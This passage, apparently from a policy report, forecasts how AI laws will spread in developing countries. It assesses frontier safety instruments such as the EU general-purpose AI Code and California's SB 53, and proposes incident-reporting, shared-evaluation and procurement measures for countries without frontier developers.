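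The forecast gives 40 per cent of the weight to AI's own record, 40 per cent to the early data protection rate and 20 per cent to the long-run average. It leaves out the rate since 2020, because by then privacy law had decades of precedent and the EU was offering adequacy decisions. If adoptions arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least three is 51 per cent at the slowest rate, 94 per cent at the middle one and nearly 100 per cent at the fastest. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 78 per cent. The same method gives an 85 per cent chance of fewer than ten.

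When laws spread between countries, adoptions tend to cluster rather than occur independently. Clustering makes both very low and very high totals more likely, so the table uses 75 and 80 per cent. The choice of weights matters more than this adjustment. If all the weight were on AI's own record, the chance of at least three more laws would be only about 50 per cent.

AI laws could spread faster than the spread of data protection laws suggests. Drafters can now start from Vietnam's law, which is much shorter than the EU's. Many countries already have a data protection regulator that could take on AI. A scandal could also push a bill through, as a viral video did for Brazil's law on children online. But there are strong reasons to expect slower adoption. Countries get no market reward for adopting an AI law, the EU has postponed its own duties, and American trade pressure discourages adoption.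 Data protection laws like Kenya's also already give people some protection against automated decisions.

The enforcement claim is based on the record of data protection regulators in South Africa, Brazil and Kenya, of which only Kenya's issued a fine within four years. If each of the three AI laws has a one-in-three chance of leading to a fine in the same period, the probability that at least two lead to none is 74 per cent.

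None of the three enacted laws contains the frontier testing requirement. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a small sample, puts the chance that the next law will contain it at 1 in 5, or 20 per cent. At that rate, if five more laws pass, the chance that at most one contains the requirement is 74 per cent. The table's estimate is higher, at 80 per cent, because a requirement counts only if it is in force, and because Vietnam considered one and dropped it.

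The claims about countries rest on smaller samples. Of the nine EU-style bills, only those of Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had become law by the latest reports. The other six are those of Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Canada. Indonesia's government submitted its data protection bill in January 2020, and parliament passed it in September 2022. At that pace, an AI bill would have to reach parliament by about April 2027 to pass before 2030. Indonesia's parliament has passed other bills much faster, so the probability is not higher.

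### The Fudan typology and other forecasts

Cai and Guan sort the countries of the Global South by what a government can do and what it wants. They measure capability through infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and grade it low, medium or medium-high. They use no "high" grade because almost no country in the group approaches the United States or China across the board. They judge a government's aims from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. Combining the two gives four types:

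- development-first countries, including Kenya and most other African Union members, which treat AI as a tool for farming, health and education
- rule-balancing countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam, which prefer soft law and regional coordination
- sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which have the resources to promote their own rules
- external-embedding countries, such as Pacific and Caribbean states, which take templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies

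Cai and Guan's typology fits Kenya well. They argue that development-first governments resist costly compliance rules that could limit local innovation, and the Kenyan committee gave nearly the same reason three months after their report appeared. Indonesia's broad presidential regulations also fit its type. But Vietnam had enacted a binding law seven months before the report came out.

Indonesia and Vietnam show the main weakness of Cai and Guan's typology. The two countries rank 46th and 45th in the index of government AI readiness that Cai and Guan use, and Cai and Guan put them in the same type. But Vietnam has a binding law and Indonesia has only drafts, so capability cannot explain the difference. Capability better explains when countries adopted AI strategies. In Cai and Guan's table, all five rule-balancing countries had a strategy by 2022, and none of the five development-first countries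 had one before 2023. Those dates are rough, since they list a 2023 strategy for Senegal in the table but describe it in the text as still in preparation.

Some placements also conflict with the data. Cai and Guan put Uruguay among the external-embedding countries, whose capability they call weak. Yet it ranks 55th in readiness and is ahead of all five development-first countries in the table on readiness, innovation and internet access. Uruguay may belong in its group because of where its rules come from, but in that case the grouping is not based on capability. Pakistan and Kazakhstan are missing from the table.

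A Chinese university published the report at a Chinese AI conference, and it presents China's governance initiative favourably, but not all of its conclusions serve China's position. Cai and Guan list technological dependence and cross-border data rules among the concerns about Chinese offers. They also doubt that the Global South will become a third pole in AI governance soon, and expect loose cooperation on particular issues such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. The forecast table is consistent with this expectation, because its four types of country need different things from an international agreement.

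The most useful prediction is that governments with weak institutions tend to copy one template whole, while those with stronger institutions combine several. Vietnam's AI law, which mixes templates, fits this prediction. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia combine European AI rules with Chinese filters, so the prediction works better for a single law than for a whole government.

Almada's earlier forecast is the closest to this one, because he expected AI laws to vary while sharing concepts. Bradford expected the Chinese model to spread mainly outside the democracies. That fits the spread of network equipment, but Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies, both chose European categories for their AI laws. If Crum is right that regulators will watch one another's results and copy selectively, many governments will wait to legislate until the EU's high-risk duties have applied for a year or two.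 The number of new laws by 2029 would then fall at the low end of the forecast.

### The objection from domestic politics

Considerable evidence supports the view that domestic politics decides which AI and content rules a country adopts, and that foreign models hardly matter. India's rules on synthetic media and Ethiopia's disinformation law both followed domestic events, and Kenya's AI bill failed over worries about Kenyan startups.

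Domestic politics seems to explain better than any foreign example whether and when a government legislates. The back-test failed on whether and when, which is why most of the claims about numbers and dates have probabilities well short of certainty. Foreign models explain the content of the laws better than domestic politics does. No Vietnamese interest required the law to define an AI system with the EU's elements in the EU's order, or to divide duties between providers and deployers. These choices have lasting effects because they determine which companies an inspector can question and what a court can order.

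Politicians can also cite foreign examples to argue for domestic laws. According to Putra, Dave Laksono, the deputy chair of Indonesia's parliamentary commission, asked for an AI bill and said the country was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, which he described as already having detailed rules. Singapore has preferred a light approach to AI, so the comparison relied more on its reputation than on its laws. Laksono may have wanted a bill anyway and chosen a persuasive reason, as politicians elsewhere did when they cited Germany's law on online hate speech.

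Developments in Southeast Asia by 2029 could show whether countries adopt AI laws because of a neighbour's example or because of domestic politics. Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines all rank close to Vietnam in readiness and now have a neighbour with a binding AI law. If they legislate no sooner than countries of similar readiness in other regions, Vietnam's example probably had little effect on timing. If they legislate sooner and their laws share provisions that set Vietnam's apart from the EU act, such as requiring deployers to compensate victims even when nobody broke the law, domestic politics alone would be a poor explanation.

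## What this means for frontier safety norms

By the end of 2029, probably no more than one developing country besides China will require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Governments and researchers now also expect frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect model weights from theft, report incidents and let outsiders audit the results. How much it matters that developing countries leave these norms out of their laws depends on who already enforces them and what a country with no frontier developer could add.

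### The instruments that carry the norms

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding version of these norms. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, running its own evaluations of models, and restricting or recalling them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the OECD's *Policy Navigator*, a database of AI policies.

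The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report before they release a model, describing the risks they assessed and what they did about them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also protect unreleased model weights from intruders and their own staff. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might shape what governments elsewhere expect of frontier developers.

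The Code's legal weight is modest. According to the OECD entry, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the act, but *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the Code's statement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the act if they offer their models in the EU.

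California's Senate Bill 53, a state law from September 2025, also binds developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

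The other main instruments are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose most severe risks they could not keep within set limits. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a separate statement there on working towards common risk thresholds. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

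| Instrument | Force | Participants from developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI chapter and Code of Practice | The chapter binds developers that sell in the EU; the Code is voluntary | No governments |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | No governments |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promises by companies | Zhipu AI, a Chinese company |
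| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Voluntary code of conduct for developers | India, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, among others, as "Friends" |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary promises by companies | No governments |
| International network of AI institutes, 2024 | Joint testing, no legal powers | Kenya |

Most of this participation commits a government to very little. A Friend of the Hiroshima process endorses the code of conduct but has no duty to apply it to anyone. Kenya's place in the network involves more work because its officials help test models.

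### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues wanted to know what governments have done about models that companies build elsewhere. They chose 19 countries and the EU, none of which had a developer that had trained a model above California's threshold, by outside estimates. They then searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 for rules on four subjects:

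- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or checking developers' claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers included a text only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to such models, such as help with making biological weapons. They counted each relevant section as one provision. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded an absence to distinguish it from a gap in their work. An AI model proposed most of the coding, the researchers checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

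The 101 texts studied contain 382 provisions. Only 85, or 22 per cent, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. A regulator can test for a banned capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

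Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but a later section counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as such a duty. No developing country in the sample imposes one.

The count has some limits. Schwab and colleagues built their four subjects from EU, OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was bound to score well. They did not choose the countries at random, and they left out defence and national security. They also recorded what texts require, not what happens in practice, which can be stricter or looser. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

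The sample includes six developing countries, as well as Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

| Country | Subjects covered, out of four | Binding now | What would reach a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 provisions in criminal, judicial and electoral rules | AI bill, before Congress since 2023 |
| Chile | 3 | Nothing | AI bill, opposed at public hearings |
| India | 4 | One provision, in the 2026 internet rules | Voluntary guidelines only |
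| Kenya | 4 | Nothing | AI bill, which a Senate committee has since rejected |
| Nigeria | 2 | Nothing | Digital economy bill |
| Peru | 1 | A criminal statute | Nothing |
| South Africa | 0 | Nothing | Nothing; the draft AI policy was dropped in April 2026 |

Brazil has 18 binding provisions, second only to the EU, but none applies to the companies that train models. One set governs how courts use AI, and another covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Peru has had an AI law since 2023, yet the researchers found nothing there on assessing or evaluating general-purpose models. The law's risk tiers apply to uses such as hiring, so a country can have a risk-tier law without any frontier safety norms.

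Of the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, only Brazil's would require developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents. Schwab and colleagues write that all four would, but they found no reporting provision in Chile or Nigeria, and Kenya's only one is a promise in its national strategy to set up a reporting channel. This is another reason to think Brazil is the most likely exception to the forecast.

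### The case that non-adoption hardly matters

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so other countries' laws may have little effect on how those models are developed. The policy writer Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that other governments cannot shape frontier development and should stop trying. He expects developers to ask the US government for help escaping any EU duty that becomes a real burden. He doubts that the EU Code adds much to California's law and thinks a UN agreement cannot restrain a major power that objects to it.

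Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. He argues that it lets American opponents of AI regulation dismiss safety as a European idea, and that a smaller government spends scarce bargaining power on a benefit that goes mostly to others. He advises these governments to prepare for misuse, because criminals may strike first where officials are least ready. He also wants them to prepare for losing income to foreign AI companies that they cannot tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise advises these countries to compete at using frontier AI.

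In an online forum discussion of Leicht's essay, Oladimeji objects that it is really about places like Canada, the EU and Britain, which have working institutions and economic weight. Leicht's argument about bargaining power is stronger for developing countries, because if the EU cannot make an American developer change a model, Nigeria certainly cannot. But Oladimeji adds that a Nigerian official who understands misuse can protect Nigerians better and contribute more at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In a ministry with two or three AI specialists, the same people would do both jobs, so the trade-off that worries Leicht is smaller.

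Schwab and colleagues point out that most governments in their sample already do what Leicht recommends, because their rules apply to public agencies, platforms, banks and other users of AI. But these rules are incomplete, and the work of governing deployment is still largely undone. More than half of the prohibitions name nobody who would notice a breach, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own.

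### What a country without a frontier developer can affect

Open-weight models weaken the argument that only the developer's home country matters. California's law does not reach a company in Lagos that downloads a model and trains away its refusals, and Nigerian law may be the only one that easily can. Slaughter and May describe a related gap in the EU rules. In distillation, a smaller "student" model can learn much of what a larger "teacher" model can do, but the computing power that trained the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A capable student can therefore fall below the EU's threshold, and small models are also the easiest for a local company to afford to run. National laws cannot recall a file that anyone can copy, but they can reach the companies that host it and the people who misuse it.

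Data centres give a government more direct control. When a developer serves its model from a data centre in Brazil or Malaysia, a copy of the weights is stored there, and an intruder or a bribed technician could steal it. The host government can inspect the site, require the operator to report break-ins and prosecute thieves. Weights stolen in one country would no longer be protected in any other, so weight security is where a developing country's laws could matter most to the rest of the world. The EU Code already calls for signatories to protect their weights. Schwab and colleagues did not study rules on weight security, and it is unclear whether any developing country has them.

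Incidents happen where people use the models. If a model gives dangerous medical advice only in Hausa, the evidence will appear in Nigeria and Niger, probably far from the developer's offices. The AI Incident Database, a public record, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of the rise may come from better reporting. None of the texts Schwab and colleagues examined creates a body to compare incidents across developers' models.

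A government can also set conditions when it buys AI. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires public bodies to check generative AI systems before use and again after a major update. Several governments buying on the same terms would have more influence than one, but a small ministry's contract is worth little to a frontier developer. So such terms will work best when they require evidence the developer already produces for someone else.

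UN votes are the weakest of these forms of influence. Developing countries hold roughly 130 of the 193 seats in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are not binding, so the United States can ignore them. The votes can still settle vocabulary and decide which organisation runs training, as happened with cybercrime. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants in a session at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 discussed the EU Code as a possible model for international cooperation.

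If a country does not adopt these norms, that therefore probably changes little about how a frontier developer tests a model before release. It has more effect after release, on whether anyone notices a failure and whether anyone can act against people who steal, modify or misuse the model.

### Whether the EU Code becomes a worldwide baseline

Developing countries would need fewer rules of their own if developers applied the EU Code everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise the arguments of two writers who disagree about whether they will. Iradukunda (2025), of the ILINA Program, an African research programme, argues that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures act on the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

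Christoph (2026) contrasts AI rules with the GDPR. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the GDPR, it made no sense to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere but vary the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers very little. Writing two sets of documents costs almost nothing compared with training a model. In Bradford's terms, the documents are divisible. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model, provided the EU specifies them soon enough.

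The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Code contains both kinds of duty. A developer tests a model once for whether it helps with biological weapons and, if necessary, retrains it once, so a user in Nairobi gets the same safer model as a user in Paris. Protecting the weights also benefits everyone. But developers send their safety and incident reports to the AI Office in Brussels, and Kenya's government has no right to see them. The Code will therefore probably set a baseline for models worldwide, but for information and accountability only in Europe.

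Some evidence supports Iradukunda on the model. Slaughter and May write that serving different models in different regions often takes too much computing power, and they cite Anthropic as having already made a change worldwide to comply with EU rules. But the Anthropic example concerns watermarks in AI-written text, which are a weaker test than a costly safety measure. Slaughter and May also expect some providers to delay features or withhold products from Europe, in which case the Code would protect nobody. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that the effect is harder to see in AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

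It is also hard to credit the Code for safety frameworks, because companies had promised them in Seoul 14 months before the Commission published the Code, and California now requires them too. If the EU stopped enforcing its rules, most large American developers would still have reasons to test their models, such as other laws or their public commitments. The Code probably matters most for developers that would otherwise do less, but they are also the most likely to refuse to sign it.

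A worldwide baseline would still not meet all the needs of developing countries. Safeguards that pass European tests can fail in Zulu or Kinyarwanda, and anyone who retrains an open-weight copy can remove them. Local testing would therefore be useful even if Iradukunda is entirely right.

### When "safety" means control of speech

A government can use the language of AI safety to control what people say. In China, a chatbot must pass a security assessment before launch that includes a test of whether it refuses forbidden political questions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A ministry in another country that copied this procedure could accurately call it a pre-release safety test.

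Vietnam's AI law is closer to the kind that developing countries are drafting. The final text omits the first draft's duties to test the riskiest general-purpose models and adds a ban on false content that could seriously harm national security or public order.

Schwab and colleagues found only one binding duty outside the EU requiring private companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities, in India's 2026 internet rules. The duty applies to platforms and concerns unlawful material that users post. It does not cover a model that fails or helps someone build a weapon. Much of the material may be harmful, such as sexual images of children, but a count of "AI incident reports" under this rule would mostly measure the policing of content.

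Lists of frontier risks can also blur the line between safety rules and content rules. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, an international meeting on AI and law, listed large-scale manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI as areas where they thought governments should set absolute limits. Manipulation by AI is a real danger, but somebody has to decide which persuasion counts as manipulation, and a government facing an election has an interest in the answer. Experts can largely agree on whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a video harms national unity.

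Officials in Washington and London have worried that AI safety bodies might become censors. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship. The international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. A developing country that presents a speech rule as AI safety would strengthen this suspicion and make American cooperation on real testing less likely.

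There is no well-known case of a government using a frontier testing duty against a critic, but hardly any government has such a duty. The concern that governments could misuse one rests mainly on cybercrime laws, such as Tanzania's, that drew on a respected foreign text but added a speech offence. That history is a good reason to write frontier safety rules narrowly.

### An assistance package for frontier safety

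Cybercrime law shows that assistance can work even in countries with small ministries. Governments filled in the blanks in a complete text. Police forces already existed and wanted the new powers, so they enforced the resulting laws. Countries that joined the Budapest Convention also got continuing help with investigations. The main failure was that safeguards disappeared as the text passed from one drafter to the next. A frontier safety package could have three parts, each able to use institutions that most countries already have.

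Schwab and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Gomez and others, argue that an incident-reporting clause can be enforced only if it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Few existing rules include all four.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
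| Brazil, rules for courts | Another public body | Harmful event involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| India, cybersecurity guidelines | National cyber emergency team | Includes AI-assisted attacks | Six hours | None stated |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could spread through the system | "Immediately" | None stated |

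Brazil's rule is complete but covers only the courts. A template clause could combine its 72-hour reporting deadline with India's use of a cyber emergency team to receive reports, so a poor country would not need to create a new regulator. The duty should fall on hospitals, banks, telephone companies and public agencies that use a general-purpose AI model, because a foreign developer could ignore it. The clause should name its triggers, such as a death, a serious injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a major security breach. Otherwise the existing reporting channel would keep its old triggers, and a model failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service might go unreported.

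Iradukunda suggests that a government could give such reports consequences it cannot impose itself by recording incidents under the EU Code's categories of harm and sharing them with the AI Office, which can investigate the developer and restrict the model. Reports could use the Commission's published template, under which reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

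The clause needs its own protection against misuse. In the cybercrime texts, the exemption for security testing was in a separate paragraph, which the Commonwealth's drafters cut. The definition of an incident should therefore itself exclude anything that consists only of what a person said or published, so that a drafter would have to rewrite the offence to remove the limit. A determined government could still do so, but journalists and donors could easily see the change.

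**Shared evaluations.** Many countries assign someone to test AI systems, but few specify what a system must do to pass. A regional testing team could write those standards once and use them to test released models in languages that developers neglect. It should not expect to test models before launch, since even specialist evaluators often get only days of access. Kenya's experience in the international network is the nearest precedent, and Singapore has already published testing tools for others to use. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* proposes a joint framework between the African Union and the EU, which could fund and host such a team.

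As Iradukunda warns, better-resourced partners tend to choose the methods and the agenda in arrangements like this, so African members should choose the languages and the harms to test. The results should also go to a body that has the power to act. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the mapping that have an evaluation body, only the EU has empowered it to act on its findings. A procurement office can act without new legislation by refusing to buy a model that fails.

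AI testing may also require a change to criminal law. Evaluators who test whether a model can write attack programs will end up possessing them, and Tanzania's cybercrime act has no exemption for security testing. Donors should ask for such an exemption before funding AI testing in a country with a similar law.

A standard procurement contract could require the supplier to provide its published safety framework and a summary of its test results, and to report incidents elsewhere that affect the same model. It could also require a new test in the country's main languages after each major update, and as much notice as the law allows before access ends. These terms would add little work for the supplier, which already produces much of this material to meet EU or California rules. They should apply equally to American, Chinese and local models. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that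 requiring evidence is neutral as to where a model was built, whereas favouring domestic suppliers is a first step towards a protectionism that entrenches a country's disadvantage.

Procurement terms are most likely to work quickly, because a finance ministry can adopt them without a vote in parliament, but they cover only what the state buys. The incident clause reaches further but needs legislation, and parliaments have been slow to pass AI bills. The clause would probably pass faster as an amendment to a cybersecurity or telecommunications law that an agency already enforces. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that EU rules can offer lessons even to countries that do not want hard regulation, and borrowing a reporting template is an easy way to apply those lessons.

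The package also needs a reward for taking part, comparable to the help with investigations that the Budapest Convention provides. A frontier-safety network could give members early warning of incidents in other countries and the results of shared tests. These would be useful even to a government with no interest in regulating developers.

Donors should also plan from the start to measure whether the package works, which the Council of Europe has had trouble doing for its cybercrime training. If a donor gets more applications than it can handle at once, it could choose the first group of countries at random and help the rest two years later. Comparing the two groups' incident reports, tests and contracts over those two years would show whether assistance had changed anything beyond the text of the rules.
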